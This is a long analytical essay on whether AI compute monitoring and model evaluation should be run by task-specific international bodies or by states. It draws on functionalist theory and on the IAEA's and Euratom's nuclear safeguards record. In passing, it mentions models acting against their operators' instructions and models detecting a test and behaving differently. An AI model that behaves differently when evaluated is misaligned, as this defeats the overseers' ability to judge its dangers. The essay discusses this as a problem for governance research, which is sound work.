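# Should international bodies for AI compute monitoring and model evaluation be organised by function or by territory?

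## The question: who should monitor AI computing power and test AI models

Developers train the most capable AI models, called frontier models, on tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Some governments worry that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or that it could act against its operators' instructions. They have two technical ways of tracking AI development. One is monitoring compute, the processing power that training needs, by finding out where the chips are, who controls them and what large training runs they perform. The other is model evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour and the strength of the protections its developer has built in.

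Monitoring AI computing power and testing AI models both involve work across borders. A Californian company may train a model on Taiwanese chips in a data centre on the Persian Gulf and sell access to it in Germany. Many people have therefore proposed giving the work to an international organisation, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material. Such an organisation is a functional body, meaning that it is defined by a single task and governs no territory. The alternative is to leave the work to territorial authorities, which are states, or unions of states such as the EU, with general legal power over the people, firms and property in their area. The dispute between these two approaches is much older than AI.

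### Compute monitoring

Monitoring begins with chip records. A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the chips for frontier training, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. Recording each chip's serial number, buyer and destination when it leaves the factory can therefore cover most of the supply. Keeping the records accurate is harder, because someone has to update them whenever an owner resells, moves or scraps a chip. Buyers can also hide who holds the chips by passing them through shell companies. Even when the owner is known, the user may be someone else, since a cloud company can own chips in one country and rent them by the hour to a customer in another.

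Data-centre reporting closes part of the gap. The operator tells an authority where the facility is, how many chips it holds, how much electricity it can draw and who rents large blocks of capacity. The authority can check some of this from outside. 20,000 modern AI chips and their cooling draw roughly thirty megawatts, which requires a grid connection and a cooling plant that a satellite can photograph. Someone has to go inside and read serial numbers to check the number of chips.

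The last step concerns the training run. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, an operation being one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Legislators pick a threshold and attach duties to runs above it. The EU's AI Act has one at 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models has one at 10^26. A monitor can reach the count in two ways. From the side of the model, the usual rule of thumb is

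operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word-pieces of its training text. (For every token, each parameter costs about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure corrects it.) A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text thus needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. From the side of the hardware, the count is the number of chips, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed the run achieves, times the duration. Take 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and suppose the run achieves 40 per cent of it. They perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and finish the model in about 52 days.

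A monitor with both sets of figures can compare them. If the chips ran for 100 days, they could have done nearly twice the work that the declared model needed, and the operator would need to explain the difference. The explanation may be harmless, since the same chips also serve customers and run experiments that fail. But telling these uses apart requires logs of what the chips were doing, which developers treat as trade secrets. The threshold is also a rough proxy for danger. Better training methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and developers can improve a model considerably after its main training run, so somebody has to keep revising the threshold.

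### Model evaluation

A tester first needs access to the model, and there are several levels of access. Any customer can query a model through its public interface. To learn what the model could do for someone who had broken its protections, the tester needs a version with those protections reduced, which normally only the developer can supply. Deeper access lets the tester read the model's intermediate reasoning or work directly with its weights, the parameters that make up the model.

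Someone then has to design the tests by choosing a danger and writing tasks that approximate it, such as breaking into a practice network or spotting the error in a laboratory protocol. The tasks have to stay private, because they stop being a valid test if a developer trains a model on them, even by accident. Some of the best questions about nuclear weapons, biological weapons and parts of cybersecurity depend on state secrets that governments hesitate to share with allies, let alone with an international staff.

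Running the tests takes skill and money. A model's score depends on the tools, number of attempts and budget used, so a tester who makes a weak effort gets a reassuring result.

Interpreting the results is probably the hardest part. A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may show only that the tester failed to bring it out, or that the model detected the test and behaved differently. To conclude from a score that a model is too dangerous to release, someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no test can settle.

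Compute monitoring and model evaluation also differ in how much they depend on physical access. Chips, transformers and power lines stand on a state's territory, and that state decides who may enter the site. Monitors can learn something from satellite pictures, sales records and electricity data, but they need the state's permission to go inside. A tester in Nairobi can question a model on servers in Texas without anybody travelling, provided the developer agrees. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough chips can run the tests without asking. A company therefore usually controls access to a model, but its home state may order it to cooperate or to refuse, so model evaluation still depends partly on territory.

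### The argument for organising by function

The classic statement of the functional view is *A Working Peace System*, a 1943 pamphlet by David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist who worked on postwar planning in London during the Second World War. Many of his contemporaries wanted a regional or worldwide federation to restrain the nation-state. According to Rosenboim (2013), in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, Mitrany thought a federation would reproduce the state's faults on a larger scale. He objected to regional unions because neighbours may not share interests, and to unions of democracies because their advocates overestimated how much democracies agreed.

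His alternative, in outline, starts from needs that people in different countries share, that no state can meet alone, and that experts can identify. For each need, he argued, governments should set up an agency whose authority comes from its task and is limited to it. The task also determines who belongs to the agency, how far it reaches and what powers it needs, a principle Mitrany called "technical self-determination". Governments don't have to settle arguments about sovereignty first, because each state hands over only the particular powers the task requires, bit by bit, rather than giving up sovereignty in general.

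Mitrany held that systems of legal pacts such as the League of Nations break down because member states care less about enforcing the pact than about their immediate interests. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (1948), he complained that reformers state their domestic aims in terms that show how to reach them, yet accept nothing short of perfection in world affairs. He told his readers, "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety." According to Anderson's *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998), the drafters of the United Nations Charter took his ideas into account when they provided for the UN's specialised agencies.

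Rosenboim argues that states remain sovereign and powerful territorial units in Mitrany's scheme, with a network of non-territorial agencies alongside them, although readers sometimes think he predicted the end of the state. She also points to his interest in business. He advised the multinational Unilever on international politics from 1943, and he expected public agencies to borrow methods from companies that already worked across borders, and later to regulate those companies. That part of the theory fits AI rather well, since private firms hold most of the chips, models and expertise.

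Other parts fit less well. Mitrany wanted institutions to grow out of practical needs such as transport or currency exchange, and distrusted designs that started from abstract goals such as peace and security. Inspecting data centres has much to do with security, and gives the inspected state no service comparable to a railway. One of his favourite examples, the Tennessee Valley Authority, raises a different doubt because it was a functional body inside a territorial authority. Mitrany admired this American agency, which built dams and sold electricity across a river basin spanning several states, because its area followed the river instead of state lines. But the US Congress created it and gave it legal powers.

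In "Unraveling the Central State, but How?" (2003), the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks distinguish two types of governance that can coexist. General-purpose units, such as nations, provinces and towns, handle many tasks. They have only a few levels, last a long time, and include each person in just one unit per level. Task-specific units, such as American school districts or water districts, do one thing, can overlap, and come and go as needs change. Hooghe and Marks see both types as answers to the difficulty of coordinating many authorities. General-purpose units reduce it by keeping the number of authorities small, while task-specific units divide the work so that each authority seldom has to deal with the others. Task-specific units usually operate within a legal framework that general-purpose units provide. If that also holds internationally, the choice for AI is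 less stark than either side's slogans suggest, and the more interesting question is which powers the general-purpose units keep.

### The argument for organising by territory

The legal half of the territorial argument goes back to the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the court, which found for Turkey on its president's casting vote. The judges also said that a state has wide freedom to apply its laws to events abroad but may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. Lawyers still use this distinction.

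Lawyers have attacked the generous half of that distinction ever since, and later treaties reversed the result for collisions on the high seas. The restrictive half still holds, so enforcement jurisdiction, the legal power to enter a building or seize equipment, belongs to the state where the building is. Any other state needs that state's consent, and so does an international body, which has no territory of its own. A state can still put pressure on foreigners from home by fining a local subsidiary or closing its market to a product. This is also territorial power, and its strength depends on how much the foreigner wants to sell there.

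The political half of the argument is that technical tasks stop being purely technical once they burden someone. The training-run threshold is an example. The model in the calculation above, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. A committee of experts that moved the line would be deciding which companies, from which countries, carry a burden, and governments would notice.

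Stanley Hoffmann, who taught international politics at Harvard, argued in the 1960s that states may cooperate successfully in the "low politics" of economic and social matters, but that this will have little or no effect on the "high politics" they guard for themselves (summarised in Ruggie and colleagues' 2008 introduction to the reissued *Beyond the nation state*). He was writing while President de Gaulle was resisting European integration in the name of French sovereignty. In *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, Hoffmann (1966) also charged supporters of functional agencies with forgetting Auguste Comte's maxim that one destroys only what one replaces. The nation-state is a form of social organisation, and an agency for a single task does not supply another one. Hoffmann's division counts against a functional AI body if advanced chips and frontier models are high politics. Governments that restrict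 chip exports on grounds of national security evidently think they are.

### The functionalists' reply

A functionalist can answer the point about enforcement by saying that consent is enough. States can agree to inspections in advance, by treaty, in return for the assurance that inspectors will visit their rivals too. They can withdraw consent later, but only in public, and other states learn something when a government turns inspectors away. On this view, an international body has to produce findings that states believe, but it doesn't need police. An agency that is known for competence and belongs to no country may do that better than any government reporting on a competitor. How useful the findings are depends on how other states respond to them.

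The political objection drew a longer reply from Ernst Haas, an American political scientist who rebuilt Mitrany's theory in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964). Haas focused on the bargaining between national governments and the bodies above them, to which Mitrany had paid little attention. In his account, leaders set up a joint body for a limited purpose, and groups such as unions, firms and professions find that they can get things from it and press for more. Its staff encourage them and monitor how governments keep their promises. Pressure builds to give the body related tasks, a process Haas called "spillover". Politics therefore enters at every stage, and the body grows because some people benefit from its growth. Haas rejected Hoffmann's sharp distinction between high and low politics and predicted that European integration would overcome it. But he thought the process could be reversed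 and, as Ruggie and colleagues note, allowed for outside shocks, changes of leadership and eruptions of nationalism.

Haas's own evidence was mixed. He studied the International Labour Organization, which should have been a promising case because its members send representatives of workers and employers as well as of governments. It built up a substantial body of labour law and drew non-state organisations into a network around labour questions. But Haas concluded that it could not overcome the politics of its member governments. Labour, management and governments had no common ideology or interests, so they agreed only on what another scholar, Robert Cox, described as the "lowest common denominator of neutral technical services".

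In later work Haas listed the features that help an international organisation to learn and to outgrow its original mission. They include a strong executive head, a budget that does not depend on the members' goodwill, professional staff, openness to outside experts, and the absence of deep political divisions among the members. A founding treaty can provide for most of these, but it can do little about the divisions, which for AI run between the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced developers.

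Haas's revision makes functionalism more believable but less comforting. Mitrany argued that functional bodies could avoid the fight over sovereignty. Haas expected a series of smaller fights, some of which the functional body would win if enough influential people came to depend on it. It is not obvious who those people would be for compute monitoring, since few companies will lobby for more inspection of their own data centres. Model evaluation may have better prospects, because a developer might value one respected test result that it could show to many governments.

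### One body or many

Whether AI governance needs a single central institution or could work with many is a separate question, though the two are often confused. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define centralisation as the degree to which one global institution handles the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues. They place trade, under the World Trade Organization, near the centralised end of a spectrum and environmental policy, with its hundreds of overlapping agreements, near the other.

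Whether to centralise in that sense is a separate question from whether to organise by function or by territory. Governments could set up one functional body for all of AI, or separate ones for chips, testing and standards. Territorial authorities could act independently, or coordinate closely under common rules. Someone could favour functional bodies and oppose a central one, as Mitrany, who wanted a separate agency for each need, seems to have done.

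Some of what Cihon and colleagues found still bears on the choice between function and territory, because most functional bodies start with a treaty, and treaties are slow to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The round that opened in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties, though it also covered far more than tariffs, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay. Cihon and colleagues also expect a powerful body to face a choice between strict rules with few members and weak rules with many. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement, for instance, gave up most binding obligations so that the United States could join without a vote in its Senate. But scattered institutions can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, for years encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons,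 which are potent greenhouse gases.

In 2020 they concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues, possibly including large-scale compute, could do good, but that a badly designed one might prove "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also warned that the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, which had express American support, may simply have put the power of a state into institutional form. This favours the territorial side, because the strength of such bodies would then be weak evidence for the merits of organising by function.

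### Four powers

"Who should govern AI?" is too broad a question to ask about institutions as different as a nuclear inspectorate and a banking committee. Governing a technology involves at least four powers, which different bodies can hold: setting rules, monitoring activity, judging whether that activity follows the rules, and enforcing them.

| Power | In compute monitoring | In model evaluation |
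|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Fixing thresholds and reporting duties | Deciding which dangers to test for and where the limits lie |
| Seeing | Getting chip records, workload logs and entry to data centres | Getting access to the model, including versions with reduced protections |
| Judging | Deciding whether the declared runs match the chips | Deciding whether the results cross a limit |
| Compelling | Fining an operator, seizing chips, cutting off supply | Fining a developer, stopping a release, closing a market |

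The functional argument is most plausible for monitoring computing power and evaluating models, where expertise and neutrality matter, while the territorial argument is most plausible for enforcing compliance, which requires legal power to coerce. This follows from the theory, but we need evidence from other fields to judge whether these powers can be separated in practice without the whole arrangement failing.

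Evidence would favour the functional side if a task-specific body saw things that a powerful state would have preferred to hide, reached an unwelcome judgement on the evidence, and governments then acted on that judgement even though this disadvantaged them. It would also favour that side if such a body had gained new powers over time because the task required them, as Mitrany and Haas both expected. Evidence would favour the territorial side if inspectors lost access when a government withdrew consent, if judgements stalled in a vote of member states, or if firms ignored rules until some country closed its ports or market to them. A body that checks only how governments supervise their own firms would fall in between, because its task is international but only the states inspect the firms directly.

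Disputes are far more informative than quiet years, because a body's smooth running is compatible with either theory when no state stands to lose from its findings. Governments also tend to create functional bodies where they already agree, so a body that works may owe its success to that agreement. Its record would then be a poor guide to a field in which the leading states do not trust each other.

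## Nuclear inspections: the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for proposals to put AI under international inspection. Governments founded it in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. It has 181 member states, about 2,500 staff and a 35-state Board of Governors, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*.

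An earlier proposal, the Baruch Plan, was far more ambitious. The United States put it to the United Nations in 1946, and it would have given an international authority control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those that discuss the plan attribute its failure to Cold War tension, excessive secrecy, American domestic politics and fears for sovereignty, and one adds that the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. Under the IAEA, which governments agreed on a decade later, states keep their reactors and enrichment plants and the agency checks them.

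### How safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, and does so by signing a separate "comprehensive safeguards agreement" with the IAEA.

The state then declares what material it has and where. Plant operators do the measuring and report to a national authority, which reports to Vienna. One of the main documents is an itemised list of everything in a plant, by type, quantity, location and physical form. The agency divides each plant into zones and draws up a balance for each zone, usually once a year:

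material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is almost never zero, because scales and chemical analyses are slightly off and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. To decide how much of a gap matters, the agency uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 per cent of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium below 20 per cent, which would need more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

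Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and finds 207 kg at the end. Then 3 kg are unaccounted for. Suppose also that each stock figure has a standard error of 1 kg and each of the two flows a standard error of 2 kg. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the balance is

√(1² + 2² + 2² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 kg

so a gap of 3 kg is unremarkable. An inspector who can live with one false alarm in twenty sets the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or 5.2 kg. With that rule, the inspector would notice the removal of 8 kg about four times in five.

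If the plant were ten times larger and the percentage accuracy stayed the same, the standard error would grow to 32 kg and the alarm level to 52 kg. The chance of detecting the same 8 kg would fall to about 8 per cent, barely above the false-alarm rate. Japan designed a reprocessing plant of this size at Rokkasho, to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year.

Accounting therefore isn't enough on its own. Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage halls so they can tell whether anyone has opened or moved something since they last measured it. They call this "continuity of knowledge", and if they lose it, they have to measure everything again. They also count items, check seals and wipe surfaces for dust. The mix of isotopes in a speck of uranium shows how enriched it is, so the evidence of a secret enrichment plant is hard to clean away. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium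 opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's totals for 2025 as nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 24,000 seals verified, nearly 1,000 samples and over 2,800 commercial satellite images.

The agency draws a conclusion on each state about once a year. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how analysts compare what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and any other available information, including news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. She attributes much of the system's reliability to the overlap between these sources, since a false declaration must agree with evidence the state does not control to go undetected.

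The agency's statement for 2025, as summarised in Elbalad News' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, covers 190 states and nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 sites. For 75 states, the agency concluded that *all* nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For another 95, it could conclude this only for *declared* material. It reached no conclusion for 11 states with little or no nuclear activity, because they still have an old form of agreement that severely limits its checks. The regular budget for this work has been somewhat over €150 million a year, enough to buy perhaps 6,000 AI chips at around $30,000 each.

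### Who holds which power

States set the rules, by negotiating the treaty and by approving model agreements on the Board. The agency does the seeing, but only as far as each state's agreement allows. A state can even reject individual inspectors, as Iran did with several of the most experienced ones in September 2023. (Euratom, the European nuclear community, has stronger rights inside its members' territory.)

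The IAEA's professional staff report what they found and what they could not explain, and the 35 governments on its Board vote on whether a state has broken its agreement.

The agency can compel very little. The Board may cut off a state's technical help and recommend that the General Conference, where every member has a vote, suspend the state's membership rights. It can also report the case to the UN Security Council. The Council's five permanent members, each of which can veto a decision, are the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

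### Iraq and the limits of a declaration

During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, and the declared material matched the accounting records. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to open its weapons programmes to inspection anywhere in the country. Inspectors soon found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly with electromagnetic separators, a method from the 1940s that few people expected anyone to revive. On 28 June 1991, a team photographed trucks carrying the separators away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not entered.

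The accounting had worked as designed, but the design was too narrow. It could show that declared material was still there, but it gave almost no information about material or plants that Iraq had never declared.

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997. States that accept it must also report uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of parts for enrichment machines, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit these places at short notice and take samples. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* puts the notice at 24 hours, or sometimes only two, and reports 183 such visits that year. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) ranks the comprehensive agreement plus the protocol as the strongest widely used system for verifying non-proliferation. The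 agency's annual statement distinguishes between "all" and "declared" material because the agency gives the wider assurance only to states that have the protocol in force.

This is good evidence for Haas, who expected functional bodies to acquire new powers as their tasks demanded. But the agency's powers grew only as far as each government allowed. The protocol remains voluntary, and by the end of 2025, 138 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had it in force. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt are among those that have declined it. The unlimited access in Iraq came instead from Iraq's defeat in war and an order from the Security Council.

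Iraq tested the agency again in 2003. Inspectors had returned in November 2002, and on 7 March the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States, which had relied on the uranium claim, invaded less than two weeks later, and its own search teams afterwards found no active nuclear programme either. The agency, a functional body, had reached a correct judgement that its most powerful member did not want to hear, but this did not prevent the invasion.

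### North Korea's broken seals

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and brought its safeguards agreement into force in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. Inspectors took samples to check this, and the samples pointed to several occasions over several years. Laboratories can date a separation because part of any stock of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate. American satellite photographs also showed two places that looked like hidden waste stores.

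In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused and the next month announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants, with IAEA inspectors on site to confirm the freeze.

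When that agreement collapsed in December 2002, North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It let some back in 2007 and expelled them again in April 2009. By then it had tested one nuclear weapon, and it tested another the following month. The agency has since monitored the programme mainly by satellite, and the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return as a priority.

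The inspectors' chemical analysis showed within months that North Korea's declaration was false, though they needed one state's intelligence to know where to look next. Their expulsion also gave other governments a clear warning, as the functionalist argument about consent predicts. The warning was of limited use because China would not support severe pressure on its neighbour and nobody wanted a war in Korea.

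### Iran since June 2025

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. It also applied the Additional Protocol for some years without ratifying it, but stopped in February 2021. At the end of May 2025 the agency gave its Board an assessment of undeclared nuclear material and activities at three Iranian locations. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for the material and activities, and that the locations had been part of a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

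On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency halted its inspections when the attacks started and withdrew its staff at the end of the month.

Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian outlet's publication of the agency's report of 13 November 2026, covers the next stage of the dispute. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July 2025. Rafael Grossi, the current director general, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared them void on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution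 against it.

Inspectors could enter undamaged sites for a while, and JNS's *IAEA: Unable to verify Iran halted enrichment after June war* reported that they had visited each one at least once, except an unfinished power plant. In February 2026, however, Iran wrote to the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the attacks. A new war began on 28 February and also included strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

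An interim accord between Iran and the United States in June 2026 seemed to offer a way to restore inspections. Grossi said it gave his inspectors access, although Iran's deputy foreign minister had said two days earlier that there were no plans to admit them (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that inspectors had still not entered any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power station.

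The agency has lost track of two things. One is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as admitting that it does not know the plant's exact location. The other is a stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which the agency estimates stood at 440.9 kg on the eve of the war. If all of it were at 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. As Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out, the inability to verify is a failure of control and is not evidence of diversion.

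Coercion has not restored access either, and the bombed sites remain closed. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of earlier UN sanctions in September 2025. The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board treats the old resolutions as back in force, but Russia and China dispute this. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, but this is a single report and deserves caution.

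Brundage, who favours an AI body modelled on the IAEA, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the bombing of Iran in June 2025. He observed that almost nobody doubted the agency's main findings on Iran, and that this had not prevented the attack. The case poses a problem for both sides of the argument about function and territory. Iran could shut the inspectors out because it controls its own soil, as the territorial view predicts. But two other states used force and destroyed some of the access that the agency had built up by consent. Until then, the agency could measure Iran's most sensitive stock to a tenth of a kilogram, and no government has since published a better count.

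### From uranium to chips

Like nuclear material, advanced chips are scarce physical objects that come from very few producers, and people who want to limit dangerous AI training tend to start with them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, uses limits on training compute as its working example and treats finding the chips as the first step.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate items with serial numbers, and none are left behind as residue in pipes. The balance formula works for them without measurement error, as long as the records are accurate and somebody checks them. If an operator claims to have 100,000 chips in a building but 8,000 of them are somewhere else, an inspector who looks for 36 serial numbers picked at random from the list has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. For this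 check to work, serial numbers would have to be hard to forge, and the inspector would have to be allowed into the building.

The first difficulty is that an AI inspectorate would have to revise its equivalent of the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium, every year or two as chips and training methods improved. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a similar amount would still be enough for a bomb today. The number of chips needed to reach a computing threshold changes much faster. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 8,000 such chips working for a year, or 32,000 working for three months. If chips were four times as fast, 2,000 could do it in a year.

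Use is harder to check than possession. To make a bomb from civilian nuclear material, somebody has to move or change it, which breaks a seal or leaves dust with the wrong isotopes. An operator can switch a chip from serving customers to training a forbidden model without taking it out of its rack. The chip looks the same afterwards, and a laboratory can learn nothing from a swab of it. The North Korean samples revealed events from years before the inspectors arrived. For chips, the closest equivalent is a log of their work, which the operator keeps, or a device that someone installed beforehand.

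Chips also have many harmless uses. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, consider the two technologies so different that the nuclear model "would not work at all well", and Hatz lists general-purpose use among the most common objections. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* offers a reasonable answer to part of this, arguing that governments negotiated the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work, which the technology alone never determined. Iran's enrichment supports this argument, since civilian programmes may also enrich uranium and the dispute has been over how much, to what level and under what supervision. Still, nuclear negotiators dealt with a small industry, while rules for AI chips would have to separate harmless from dangerous uses within ordinary cloud computing.

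Private ownership seems a weaker objection. The IAEA inspects privately run reactors in Japan because Japan accepted the obligation and passed laws that bind the companies. An AI treaty could work the same way, but it would need the home or host state's legal power over the firm, so the functional body would again depend on a territorial one.

Krawec's study is useful here because it takes the agency apart instead of arguing about the analogy as a whole. She examined 24 of the IAEA's verification tools, looked for an AI counterpart to each, and judged how feasible it would be. Three of her examples show the pattern:

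| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, scientific papers, social media posts and other open sources | Public database of model releases, chip shipments and company disclosures | High: independent researchers could build it |
| Voluntary reports beyond what an agreement requires | Extra disclosures by developers on compute use, incidents and audits | Medium: depends on the companies' goodwill |
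| Itemised inventory of all nuclear material in a plant | Confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low: needs a central authority that can demand it |

The inventory is technically the simplest tool to imagine, but it gets the lowest mark because nobody has the authority to require it. The material balance depends on this inventory. The database could start immediately, but it would collect only what developers and governments happen to reveal. Iraq's programme went undetected for years even though analysts had access to public sources such as newspapers.

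Even with such authority, an AI agency might not be able to properly inspect the countries with the most computing power. The NPT puts comprehensive safeguards on states that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers only volunteer selected facilities and may withdraw material from safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the United States at roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China at about 15 per cent. If an AI agency gave these two countries the same terms as the nuclear powers, its most thorough inspections would cover only the remaining tenth. To be of much use, it would need a kind of access that neither country has ever granted the IAEA. One of the studies in Hatz's review argues that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each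 other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons, and that no comparable understanding exists yet for AI.

Very little of this system carries over to model evaluation. A model is a file, and a thief can copy it without removing the original, so a balance of receipts and shipments could not reveal the theft. Model testers also have to establish what each new model can do, whereas safeguards inspectors don't have to decide how dangerous plutonium is, because physicists settled that in 1945.

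## Euratom: a nuclear body with legal force inside its members' territory

Civil nuclear plants in the European Union come under the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) as well as the IAEA. Iran and North Korea could send the IAEA's inspectors home, but a government or company in the EU would find that much harder, because Euratom's inspectors can get a court order if someone refuses to let them in. Euratom covers a single sector, as a functional body does, but its rules bind companies directly and have legal force throughout its members' territory.

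Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom Treaty in Rome in March 1957 to build up a nuclear industry during an energy shortage. They added safeguards mainly to satisfy the United States, according to Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). The United States was the largest supplier of nuclear material and would sell only if the material stayed in civilian use and remained traceable. The safeguards were also meant to keep West Germany from making a bomb. Euratom is still legally separate from the EU but shares its institutions, and the Commission, the EU's executive, runs the inspections.

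### What the treaty allows

Article 77 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its holder has declared. The IAEA's test instead concerns diversion to weapons. Euratom's members may use nuclear material for defence, but a company may not declare uranium for a power station and then secretly send it somewhere else.

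Operators must describe their plants to the Commission and keep accounts of their nuclear material. The Commission writes the detailed rules, and the Council, where national ministers sit, approves them. The latest version took effect on 6 July 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The Commission had consulted 85 operators and 23 national authorities beforehand (EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793*, 2023). The rules apply directly to operators, without national parliaments having to pass them into law.

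Under Article 81, the Commission consults a government once, before an inspector's first assignment in that country. After that, the inspector may at all times enter any place, see any data and speak to anyone who works with the material, as far as the task requires. Government officials may come along, provided they don't cause delay. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who must decide within three days. When waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. The country's authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

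Article 83 lists the sanctions on companies, in order of severity:

- a warning
- the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical help
- up to four months under an administrator, whom the Commission and the national government choose together
- the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material

The sanctions do not include fines, but a reactor operator that lost its fuel would have to shut down. A company can appeal to the Court of Justice, and the appeal suspends the sanction unless the court orders otherwise. If a government fails to correct an infringement, the Commission can set it a deadline and then take it to the same court. Governments never vote on whether a company has broken the rules, whereas those on the IAEA's Board voted on Iran's compliance.

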